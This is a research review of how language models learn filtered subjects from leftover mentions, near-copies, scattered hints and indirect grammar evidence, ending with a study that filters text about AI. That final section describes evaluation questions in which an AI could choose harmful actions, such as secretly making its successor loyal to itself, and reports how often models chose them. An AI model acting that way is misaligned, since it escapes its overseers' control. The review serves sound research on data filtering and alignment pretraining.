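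Results from other groups mostly agree. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to relearn medicine. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, a document-filtered model with 113 million weights needed about 130,000 tokens of medical papers to reach the unfiltered level. One with 1.03 billion weights needed about 100,000, although it had trained on nine times as much text. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models, where the share of training needed for recovery grew with model size.

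The biology models of O'Brien and colleagues seem to be an exception, since they hadn't caught up after 305 million tokens on the filtered subject. Marosi and Antal point out that this was only 0.055% of those models' original training, whereas the Rust model's return to unfiltered text equaled 13% of its original training. But the biology models were given only papers on the subject, while the Rust model's text was almost entirely about other things. It is more informative to compare the amount of text on the subject with the amount in the unfiltered model's training. For Rust that share was also about 13%. For biology it was perhaps 6%, if the 0.94% of documents that the classifier flagged were the relevant ones. The experiments then differ by a factor of about two, so they may not conflict. The biology questions also required specialist facts, which are harder to pick up than common Rust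 terms.

Filtering still makes a skill harder to train into a model than removing it after the model has learned it. Chess models that had never trained on legal replies needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it, when both started from the same probability on legal replies. Shilov and colleagues found a similar difference for biology on Wikipedia. A model that had learned the subject and then had it suppressed needed 13 million tokens to recover it, compared with 85 million or more after filtering.

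The difference was especially clear when Marosi and Antal restored only a tenth of the replies to check. Models that had once had the skill reached the target in 51 of 52 cases, though half of those were already there when the replies were restored. Models that had never had it reached the target in 5 of 13. In models that had lost the skill through one method of suppression, ordinary chess training without any replies to check brought competence back above 80% within twelve steps, while models that had never learned the skill hardly improved.

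## Biographical facts diluted in web text

Replies to check in chess are all examples of one rule, so a model that learns from one gets better at the others. But many facts don't follow a shared rule. Reading that one person was born in Leeds teaches a model nothing about where anyone else was born, so it has to learn each birthplace from text about that person. What a model can learn about a filtered subject from passing mentions therefore depends partly on how many mentions, and what kind, it needs to learn a single fact.

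In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text with invented biographies mixed in. When the biographies appeared too rarely, the models learned almost nothing from them, however long training lasted.

### Invented people in web text

Each invented person has a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A typical sentence is "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is St. Louis, MO." Each time a biography appeared in training, its five sentences were in random order, and each used one of five templates. A biography is about 100 tokens long.

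Gu and colleagues shuffled the biographies into FineWeb-Edu at a mixing ratio r, the share of training tokens that come from biographies. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, then had them complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" and counted only exact answers as correct. The table shows the results for a model with 70 million weights, trained for 32 billion tokens on a mix that included biographies of 320,000 invented people. Guessing would score 0.4%.

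| Mixing ratio | Readings of each biography (approximate) | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

To test whether the models at the top of the table just needed more training, Gu and colleagues trained the 20% version for 16 times as long. It still scored near zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times, while the 45% version had learned most of the facts after seeing each one 450 times. Learning depended on how often a fact came up relative to everything else. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, trained on fewer biographies and for less time, showed a similar jump.

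### Why a model ignores facts it has room for

The small model had more than enough capacity to store the biographies. One person's five facts contain about 46 bits of information, so the facts for 320,000 people contain about 15 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that a model can store about two bits per weight, which is 140 million bits for this model.

Their explanation is that the biographies compete with the web text for that room. Training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus. If a fact comes up in a share q of the tokens, spending one bit of capacity on it lowers the average loss by about q. Spending the bit on web text also lowers the loss, but by less and less as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. Suppose the loss on web text for a model of capacity M is C + A/M^α, where C, A and α are constants. One more bit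 then saves αA/M^(α+1), and the fact is worth storing only if, roughly,

$$q > \frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

This describes an ideal learner that uses its capacity perfectly, and real training only approximates one. But it explains the sudden jump, because all the biographies appear equally often and so cross the threshold together.

The clearest example is a model with 410 million weights. Gu and colleagues kept the mixing ratio at 20% and the training at 32 billion tokens, and varied only the number of people in the training text. They seem to have scored each model on all 1.28 million people, including those left out of its training text, so the last column gives scores converted to cover only the people in that text.

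| People in the text | Tokens between readings of one biography | Correct, all 1.28 million people | Correct, people in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 160 million | 23.5% | 93% |
| 640,000 | 320 million | 37.5% | 74% |
| 720,000 | 360 million | 39.8% | 70% |
| 800,000 | 400 million | 1.2% | 2% |
| 1,280,000 | 640 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding 80,000 people made each biography appear only a tenth less often, but the model lost nearly everything it had learned about the other 720,000. Gu and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat most of their runs, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

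A developer who wants to remove a rare fact may therefore not need to find every mention of it. The last few biographies of a person would make no difference, because other people's biographies don't help the model learn a fact that is below the threshold. In chess, by contrast, the last few replies to check made a large difference.

Short statements also reach the threshold more easily. Gu and colleagues further trained a 410-million-weight model on a mix that was 10% real Wikipedia biographies. They then added one-line summaries containing only a name, birth date and occupation, keeping the total share at 10%. When the summaries equalled 10% of the biographies' tokens, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned about 20 times as many. A short statement repeats a fact in few tokens. For the same number of tokens, passing mentions that state a fact outright might therefore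 teach it better than a long article does.

### Larger models need fewer mentions

According to the formula, the threshold frequency falls as a power of model size. To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 invented people into 100 groups that appeared at different rates, and found the rate at which each model's accuracy dropped below 80%. This rate was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. A model with ten times as many weights could therefore learn facts that were about 14 times rarer.

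The two tables suggest that the frequency needed for learning falls more slowly with model size than the fitted law predicts. The 70-million-weight model began to learn at about one reading per 100 million tokens, and the 410-million-weight model at about one per 380 million. That is a fourfold difference, compared with nearly eightfold under the law. But those runs also differed in the number of people, so they are a poor test of the law.

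Published models show the same trend. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on questions about real people and things, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact appears in web text. Larger models maintained at least 60% accuracy on less popular facts than smaller models did.

If the fitted law held far beyond the tested range, a model with 41 billion weights would need about one reading of a fact per 76 billion tokens, or 130 in a corpus of 10 trillion. Tests on small filtered models could then badly underestimate what a large one learns from leftover mentions. For the 6.9-billion-weight biology models of O'Brien and colleagues, the same arithmetic gives about 55 readings over all of training. Many technical terms may well have appeared that often in the remaining text, so the models' near-chance specialist scores suggest that few of those mentions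 stated the tested facts.

### Facts that are stored but can't be retrieved

Gu and colleagues' templates and shuffling come from earlier experiments, which showed that repetition alone isn't enough. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people with six facts each and trained models only on their biographies. They then trained each model to answer questions about half the people and tested it on the other half.

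| Text on each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography, always identical | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

The models trained on identical biographies could reproduce them almost perfectly, but the questions they could answer were mostly about birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times did no better.

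To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from a model's internal state partway through a biography. When the model had trained on identical copies of each person's biography, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had apparently learned that whoever was born on a certain date and went to a certain university works at Meta, without connecting Meta to the person's name. When the model had trained on five shuffled wordings of each biography, the classifier could identify nearly every fact from the name alone.

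The variety of passing mentions should help here, but writers often use a pronoun or a description instead of a name. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person two biographies in different words but the same order, the classifier could identify the employer from the start of the biography in 3% of cases. When they replaced every "she" or "he" with the full name, it could in 99.6%. A remark such as "she worked there until 1998" may therefore add little to what a model can recall when asked about the person by name.

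The worst of these failures probably don't carry over to web text. When Allen-Zhu and Li added varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, models also got better at answering questions about people with only one biography. When the training text included questions about half of the people from the start, models correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others, even though each person's biography was always worded the same way. Web text contains many questions and varied text on other subjects, so a model trained on it has a better chance of storing a passing mention in a usable form.

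### Co-occurring words and usable facts

A model can also learn that two words are associated without learning how they are related. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented 20 countries, their capitals, and an animal that each capital is famous for. They taught these facts to models that were already trained, using two texts. One stated each fact in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The other never put the two names in a fact in the same statement. With real names, it would state that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and then that the capital of France is green.

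| Test of LLaMA 3, 8 billion weights | Plain statements | Indirect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Name the animal a city is famous for | 100% | 100% |
| Pick it from a list | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Name the animal a country's capital is famous for | 38.8% | 92.5% |

After training on plain statements, the model gave Copperton nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not". It could complete the familiar sentence but hardly reason with the fact. A 70-billion-weight model had the same problem. The gap was smaller for real facts recently added to Wikipedia, at 61% against 75% on questions that combined several facts.

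Zhang and colleagues' indirect passages contain everything needed to work out the fact, which an ordinary remark usually doesn't, so their results don't show that passing mentions teach better than plain statements. "The minister flew home from Andoria's coast to Copperton" may be written on the assumption that Copperton is the seat of government, but it fits equally well if the minister just lives there. A model trained on many such remarks would learn to associate Andoria with Copperton, and would often guess the capital correctly on a quiz. It is doubtful that the model could use the fact for anything else, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test text of this kind. They also studied only models that had already finished their main training.

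### Counting mentions in Wikipedia

Counting how often a real fact comes up is harder than counting invented biographies. A search for "Buffalo, New York" misses passages that call it "the Queen City" or "his hometown", and a search for "Buffalo" also finds the football team. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilae-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled about 400 million mentions of people, places and things in English Wikipedia, using its hyperlinks, software that matches names to entities, and software that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to.

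Searching by label found more correct passages than searching by name for 66 to 80% of the entities tested, depending on the search method. More than 97% of the passages found through the labels were correct, even with many retrieved per entity. Adding nicknames to the name search made it worse, and in one version only 27% of the passages were correct.

Labelling pronouns and descriptions hardly improved these results, although it added more labels than either of the other methods. Gottesman and colleagues explain that the language model judging the passages received each one alone, so it couldn't identify whose policy "his Mexico City Policy" was. But their models also trained on each passage alone, so such mentions probably taught those models little about the person either.

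Models with up to 1 billion weights were trained on this text and asked factual questions. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mention either one, or page views. So counting every passage that names a filtered subject will overstate how much a model can learn about any one fact.

Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 passages that name both the subject and the answer, but hardly better on rarer ones. According to the law Gu and colleagues fitted, a model with 1 billion weights should be able to learn a fact that appears about once per billion tokens, or three or four times in a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. The law may underestimate how many passages a model needs in natural text, because many passages that name both the subject and the answer don't state the fact.

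The rarer facts may also have appeared too few times in training, since the models went through the corpus at most six times. A fact in 20 passages would have come up at most 120 times. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million weights learned invented facts rapidly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000, following a gradual curve with no sudden jump.

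With Wikipedia, too, a model could forget a fact after learning it. Gottesman and colleagues compared saved copies of the 1-billion-weight model and found that, from one copy to the next, it both learned and forgot common facts at a higher rate than rare ones.

Recent models show a gradual effect too. *KoAGE* (2026) tested five models from 2025 and 2026 on newly coined Korean words. Accuracy rose with how often a word appeared in a reference corpus. Among equally common words, accuracy was also 3.5 points higher for each year the word had existed. The reference corpus isn't the models' training text, so it may have missed more mentions of the older words.

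### Removing the documents and retraining

These counts show only a correlation. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested cause and effect by changing the training text of OLMo 2, a model whose developers published its data and saved copies from throughout training. They looked for facts that the model first got right at one saved copy and kept getting right afterwards. They then returned to the previous copy, replaced the documents that named both the subject and the answer with unrelated ones, and repeated that stretch of training.

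This changed 0.5 to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Removing every document that named either the subject or the answer lowered accuracy to that baseline. This filter removed 17 to 44% of the documents but hardly affected accuracy on other facts.

Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that earlier training text, which they didn't alter, may explain some of the knowledge that remained after the smaller removal. It can't explain all of it, because the same earlier text was there when the larger removal eliminated the knowledge. Documents that named only one of the two must therefore have contributed. Some probably stated the fact in other words. For example, a search for both "Paris" and "France" would miss "Paris, the French capital". Others may have reinforced something the model had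 partly learned earlier, in which case mentions that don't state a fact can still help a model learn it.

For quiz questions, where there may be no pair of names to look for, they used search software to remove the 1,000 best-matching documents per question. With a keyword search, this took away between 22 and 66% of the models' margin over the baseline. On a set of science questions, for example, the 1-billion-weight model fell from 89.8% to 48.3%, where the baseline was 25%. That is 64% of the margin:

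$$\frac{89.8-48.3}{89.8-25.0}=0.64$$

A language model then checked whether each document in a sample of the matches contained enough information to answer the question. Depending on the questions and the search method, 10 to 61% did. The searches were much better at finding documents on the right topic than documents that stated the answer.

These findings all concern short periods early in training, when a model learns its easiest facts. Harder facts may depend on different kinds of documents.

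### From single facts to a whole subject

Gu and colleagues expect sudden jumps to be less visible in real collections of text, because different kinds of knowledge have different thresholds. Even if every fact in a subject had the same threshold, the facts would cross it at different times, because some appear much more often than others.

Suppose beekeeping consists of 10,000 facts, and a corpus states the most common one 100,000 times, the second most common 50,000 times, the third 33,000 times and so on. Suppose also that a model learns every fact it reads at least 100 times, and that a filter removes 90% of the statements of each fact. By the fitted law, a model with ten times as many weights would need to read a fact only one-fourteenth as often to learn it.

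| Model | Facts learned | Score if the test asks about facts as often as people state them | Score if the test covers all facts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, unfiltered | 1,000 | 76% | 10% |
| Smaller, filtered | 100 | 53% | 1% |
| Larger, unfiltered | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Larger, filtered | 1,400 | 80% | 14% |

The filter reduces what the smaller model learns by nine tenths, but it would seem much less effective in a test of popular facts. The larger model learns more with the filter than the smaller one does without it. Real passing mentions would widen the gap between common and rare facts further, because they mostly repeat the common ones.

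But the facts in a subject are often related. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) explains that researchers use invented biographies because no fact in them follows from any other. In beekeeping, by contrast, a model that knows what mites do to other animals can guess some of what they do to bees. It probably needs to see such a fact less often than a random birthplace to learn it.

Skills also differ from facts in that every example of a skill counts towards the same threshold. Gu and colleagues found a similar jump when they mixed in examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers. A model with 70 million weights got 60% of new lists right after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026), a small model needed a few hundred examples to learn a simple rule and roughly ten times as many to learn a more complex one.

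A few thousand scattered mentions could be enough to teach a model a rule that applies throughout a subject, such as a common pattern in Rust code, but if the mentions were spread over thousands of separate facts, the model might learn almost none of them.

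## Facts, sentences and grammar pieced together from fragments

A filter can search only for what someone has written down. But several documents can together imply a fact that none of them states, so a model might learn that fact without ever reading a mention of it. Researchers have tested this with facts, passages of text and rules of grammar.

### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues asked whether a model could recover a censored fact from hints scattered across its training text. They gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then trained the finished GPT-3.5 model further (fine-tuning) on statements of each coded city's distance and direction from cities with real names.

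One distance places the city on a circle. A second narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually identifies the right one. The model therefore has to combine several statements to locate the city. Treutlein and colleagues used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city wouldn't reveal the answer. They also added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

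After training on about 5,000 statements per city, the models named the right city 56% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five cities. They also put 57% of their probability on the right local dish when the other options came from neighbouring countries. The prompts contained none of the distances, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

The other four tasks followed the same plan.

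| Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single flips of a biased coin | The chance of heads | Low accuracy, but the probabilities it gave showed which of two biases it had trained on in 22 of 24 models |
| Inputs and outputs of a coded function | The function's definition | Right for most simple functions, such as x + 14, but weak on those that both multiply and add |
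| Inputs and outputs from two functions with no names | Which two functions | Poor, though better than guessing |
| Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd | Each hidden value | 80% of its probability on the right value |

The two coins came up heads 70% and 80% of the time, and telling such coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were therefore combining weak evidence from many examples. They probably did this during training, because GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the city, coin and hidden-value tasks when the researchers instead included up to 200 examples in the prompt.

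GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. Its average error on distances was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. OpenAI hasn't said how the two models differ, so size may not be the only reason. Both are old now, and current models might do better.

The result means that developers who remove every statement of a fact from training text may not prevent a model from learning it. But the experiment made the inference easier in three ways than it would be for a filtered model.

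First, GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to connect the code name to the city. A filtered model has no such knowledge of the filtered subject. An ordinary model trained on records of which flowers an insect given a code name visits might identify the insect as a honeybee. A model trained without any text about honeybees would have to form the whole concept from those records.

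The code name also helped by marking every hint as being about the same thing. Hints on the web have no shared label. The models did poorly when Treutlein and colleagues left out the labels in the task with two unnamed functions.

Finally, each city took up a fifth of the training examples, with no other text mixed in. Hints about a real fact would be spread thinly through billions of documents, and Gu and colleagues found that models can learn almost nothing from invented biographies that appear too rarely. Treutlein and colleagues accept that irrelevant text in pretraining could make the inference harder, but say its variety might help. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make inferences as complex as a real danger would require.

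A model can also draw the wrong conclusion from hints. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five language models and found that they linked concepts that appeared together, whether or not the concepts were related. This produced both correct and false inferences, so a filtered model that pieces a subject together from hints may get some of it right and some of it wrong.

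### Chaining two facts

Nobody seems to have repeated the city experiment in pretraining. The closest recent tests check whether a model can combine two facts, which sounds simpler. If one document states who wrote a novel and another states where that person died, a model could in principle work out where the novel's author died. Researchers call this a two-hop question.

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built an artificial corpus with such questions and trained models to predict every token, as in pretraining. They then asked questions whose two facts were linked by a person or thing that had never been the link in a training question. A transformer, the standard design for language models, answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen also built models that explicitly pass the linking item to a second round of processing. Two of the three versions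 answered almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. When they were trained on every token, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the models could still recall both facts.

Models pretrained on natural text have similar trouble. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on 758 two-hop questions, and it got 27% right. Part of the problem was where the model stored the linking fact. After the words "was written by", the ten words its internal activity most strongly suggested included the author's name in 78% of cases. At the corresponding point in a sentence that began "The person who wrote", they included it in at most 0.1%. The model could name the author when asked, but mostly didn't retrieve the name when it needed it to answer another question. Inserting the author into the model's internal state at that point raised the score to 39%.

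Allen-Zhu, in a 2025 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of up to 8 billion weights on at least a trillion tokens each. The test prompt gave three people's birth years and paired each with another person born in the same year, for example Ann with Bob. The model then had to give Bob's birth year. No model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came in between.

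This is weaker evidence about training text, because the facts were in the prompt, and GPT-3.5 found the coded cities much more easily from training than from a prompt. Chaining two facts also differs from the city task because it fails if either fact is missing, whereas the model can miss many of the thousands of distances and still identify the city.

These failures don't offer a developer much protection, because the tests didn't let the models write out their steps. A model that reasons in writing can first recall the author and then where that person died. If a filter removes the combined fact but leaves both halves in the corpus, such a model can probably put them together when asked.

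### Passages that remain after their removal

Many developers count a text as part of the training data if it shares runs of tokens with that data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, used a strict version of this rule, in which a passage counts as a member of the training set if it shares at least one run of n tokens with any text in the set. For a 50-token passage, only an exact copy counts if n is 50, but one shared five-token phrase is enough if n is 5.

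Researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document, and for 151,598 documents it produced exactly the next 25. For each of several values of n, they deleted every 50-token stretch of the corpus that shared a run of n tokens with one of these 50-token openings, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

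| Length of shared run that leads to deletion | Share of corpus deleted | Passages the new model still completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

The passages contain about 7.6 million tokens, or 0.02% of the corpus. Liu and colleagues had to delete more than a thousand times that much text to reduce the share of completed passages to about 1%. Models with 304 million to 2.8 billion weights gave similar results.

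Near-copies in the corpus mostly explain these numbers, which seem to suggest that models can reconstruct text they have never read. Liu and colleagues picked some of the completed passages at random, searched the corpus for text that differed from them by fewer than 20 tokens, and found a match every time. One passage was from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which other pages had quoted with a few words left out. Another was a stock advertisement for an essay-writing service, which appeared with many different essay titles.

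As the filter got stricter, a larger share of the completed passages were ones that a model can work out, such as alphabetical indexes, times tables and numbered lists. Liu and colleagues checked whether GPT-2 could complete the same passages, whether a model trained on other web pages could, and whether Google's Gemini classified them as simple patterns. All three rates rose with stricter filtering. The first two checks are imperfect, since a famous quotation would also pass them, and the study doesn't report how many passages each cause explains. But the researchers found no passage that a model had composed in any more creative way.

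Most of the 40% in the first row therefore probably comes from near-copies that the filter missed, and much of the last 1% is inference from a pattern. A developer can find more of the near-copies with a search that tolerates small differences, but no search will stop a model from continuing a pattern such as the alphabet.

Chance also affected which passages a model could complete. When the researchers repeated the training five times on the text with exact copies removed, each model completed between 40% and 44% of the passages, but only 23% were completed by all five. A developer who tests one model for a particular passage could easily miss that a model from another training run would complete it.

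### Training on deliberately damaged copies

Liu and colleagues then tried to make models complete a text from fragments alone. They chose texts of about 250 tokens that were too recent for the models to have read, such as a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, none of which shared a long run of tokens with the original, and fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 9 billion weights on them. There were three kinds of damage:

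- **Chunks.** Each copy kept one short stretch of the text and filled the rest with random tokens.
- **Dropped tokens.** Each copy covered the whole text, but random tokens replaced some of the real ones, in different places each time.
- **Changed capitals.** Each copy switched letters between upper and lower case at random, which changes how the software cuts the words into tokens.

Dropping tokens did very little to hide the text. Even the smallest model could complete it word for word after training on copies in which half the tokens were random. Changing the capitals also usually failed to hide it. Splitting the text into chunks hid it much better. Most models couldn't complete the text after training on 25-token chunks, and only some could after training on 100-token chunks. Making the chunks overlap more hardly helped the models.

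The difference probably comes from how much of the text each copy covers. A copy with half its tokens missing still shows the order of the whole text, and other copies fill in the gaps, while a chunk shows only one part and little of what surrounds it. Passing mentions are more like chunks, since each is short and touches on a different part of the subject. This suggests a model will have trouble assembling a long procedure from 20-token mentions, even if together they cover every step.

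That conclusion needs some caution. The chunks were surrounded by random tokens, whereas real mentions appear in coherent text that may indicate where they belong. On the other hand, the models trained only on damaged copies of one text, so their training data was far more concentrated than any real corpus. Larger models also generally did better with the same kind of damage, so the failure with short chunks may not persist as models grow.

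The result for dropped tokens suggests that a model may still learn all of a passage that appears on many pages if a token filter hides different words on each. But a classifier will usually make similar decisions about similar pages, so it should hide the same words on different pages much more often than random dropping would.

### Grammar without the examples

A distance to Paris is evidence about one place, but a grammatical rule applies to sentences about anything, so a model can learn it from sentences that have no topic in common.

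Patil and colleagues (2024) used this to study what models learn from indirect evidence, with a method they call filtered-corpus training. They deleted every sentence containing a chosen grammatical construction from a collection of Wikipedia text and trained a new model on the rest. They then showed the model pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow the relevant rule, and counted how often it gave the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. They did this for 15 grammatical phenomena, with transformers and with LSTMs, an older type of network. According to Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, deleting all the direct examples generally had only modest effects.

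One of the test sentences is "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". Software generates these sentences, so they don't make much sense. In the incorrect version, the last word is "itself", which matches "couch" but not "patients". The filter deletes sentences in which a clause such as "who can sell some couch" comes between the subject and a word like "themselves". It keeps "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", from which a model can still learn that a word like "themselves" has to match the subject.

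Dai and colleagues wanted to know which of the remaining sentences teach the rule. They trained five models with 67 million weights on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and estimated how much each sentence had contributed. The estimate, called an influence function, avoids having to retrain the model without each sentence in turn:

$$\text{influence of sentence } i \approx \frac{1}{N}\,q^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

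N is the number of sentences. The gradient gᵢ is the direction in which a change in the weights would most affect the model's loss on sentence i, and q is the corresponding gradient for its errors on the grammar test. H adjusts for how the loss over the whole corpus responds to changes in the weights. A sentence scores highly if learning it moves the weights in the same direction as learning the grammar would. The researchers also scaled the scores so that a few sentences with very large gradients wouldn't dominate.

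For each phenomenon, the researchers removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that contained no direct example, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the models. Accuracy fell for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The drop was a median of 12 points larger than after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and ranged from 3 to 44 points. Of the 60,000 most influential sentences of any kind, a median of only 5.7% were direct examples.

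A keyword search wouldn't have found most of these sentences. They shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test than random sentences did, and deleting the 60,000 sentences with the most shared vocabulary did less damage. They resembled the test in structure, meeting some of the conditions in the filter's definition of the construction at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used for biology matches vocabulary, so it would miss indirect evidence of this kind if biology has any.

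Some of the results are less impressive than the median suggests. The largest drops were mostly in grammar that the models had barely learned. Even with the full corpus, they scored 31% on one phenomenon and 55% on another, so they had no reliable rule to lose. The filters for plurals, passives and agreement between words like "this" and their nouns were also narrow, because they deleted a construction only where it used words from the test. The model could still read "those products" and apply the pattern to "this sketch", which is a much smaller step than learning a construction it has never seen. Dai and colleagues didn't check by hand how many direct examples had slipped through, and they cite other studies in which models failed to generalise to some constructions.

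Still, these models were trained from scratch on natural text, so the experiment is better evidence about pretraining than the one with coded cities. The result is consistent with that of the chess models that had no checks in their training data but could still choose good replies to one. When a skill follows a rule that other text also follows, deleting the explicit examples leaves most of the text that teaches the rule.

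A developer might therefore want to delete the indirect evidence too, and the grammar results suggest this could do little other damage. Removing the 60,000 sentences behind one grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points. But to find those sentences, Dai and colleagues first had to train a model on the full corpus and write a test for what they wanted to remove. For a dangerous subject, that would mean building the model the filter is supposed to prevent, though a small one might be enough.

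## AI as the filtered subject

Developers may consider filtering out text about AI because a model told in its prompt that it is an AI may imitate the AIs it has read about, and many of those are villains. AI is also hard to remove with a document filter, because web pages on almost any topic may mention it.

To produce training text with little or no content about AI, some researchers removed documents about AI from modern text, and others used only text written before modern AI existed.

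### A blocklist for AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered modern text in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality text and practice questions. For the first stage of their unfiltered model, they reused the model O'Brien and colleagues had trained for the biology experiments.

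Their filter removed any document that contained certain listed terms, including "large language models", "OpenAI" and "HAL 9000", the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It removed documents with words such as "AI" and "robot" only if they also contained a word from a second set of lists, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction". The filter flagged 9.3% of the text in the first stage and 7.9% in the second, and the researchers replaced this text by repeating some of the remaining documents.

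The filter can therefore keep a neutral mention. A page about housework that mentions a robot vacuum cleaner passes if it contains none of the negative words, and so does a page with a joke about a chatbot if it has no other listed term. But the filter also removes many documents that mention AI only in passing. A single reference to OpenAI is enough to remove a whole cookbook. The two words in a pair can be anywhere in the document, so a long novel with one robot and one unrelated murder is probably removed too.

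Tice and colleagues accepted many false alarms to catch more text about AI. Their list of negative nouns includes "goals", so the filter would remove a football report that mentions a robot. The word "transformer" is enough on its own to remove a document, so the filter probably removed pages about electrical equipment. One removed document is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on networking.

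They developed the list with 529 labelled documents. They wanted it to catch all 230 that showed AIs or other non-human minds misbehaving or in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the corpus. They didn't count the neutral mentions left after filtering, so the remaining share is unknown.

### What the filter changed

The main test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them harmful but tempting. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to it. Claude wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources on AI safety, and the rest from a textbook.

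Tice and colleagues also trained models on invented documents, such as news stories and research papers, in which AIs faced situations like those in the article questions. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
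| Unfiltered, with documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, with documents about well-behaved AIs | 4% | 4% |
| Unfiltered, with documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |

Filtering alone lowered the rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs to the unfiltered text lowered it by 36 and 34 points. Once those documents were in the training text, filtering changed the rate by only a further 5 and 2 points. The documents had an advantage on the article questions because there were about 2,800 of them for each question, but none covered the textbook questions.

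The effect of filtering may be smaller than it looks. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position in the list. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first one scores exactly 50%, and a partial tendency pulls the score towards 50%. If a model picks the first option regardless of content in a share b of cases, and otherwise picks the harmful action at a rate h, its score is

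$$(1-b)\,h+\frac{b}{2}$$

Suppose the unfiltered model had the same underlying rate as the filtered one, 31%, but chose the first option 60% of the time. Then b is 20% and the score is 35%, which would explain about 4 points of the 14-point gap. The position bias was no larger than that on most prompts, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The filter also removed a lot of text that had little to do with AI, and the researchers trained each model only once.

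Tice and colleagues say the filter preserved basic AI knowledge, but they report no test of that knowledge. After fine-tuning, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven general tests, and the unfiltered model averaged 49%. One of those tests, MMLU, includes machine learning among its 57 subjects, but they report only the overall score.

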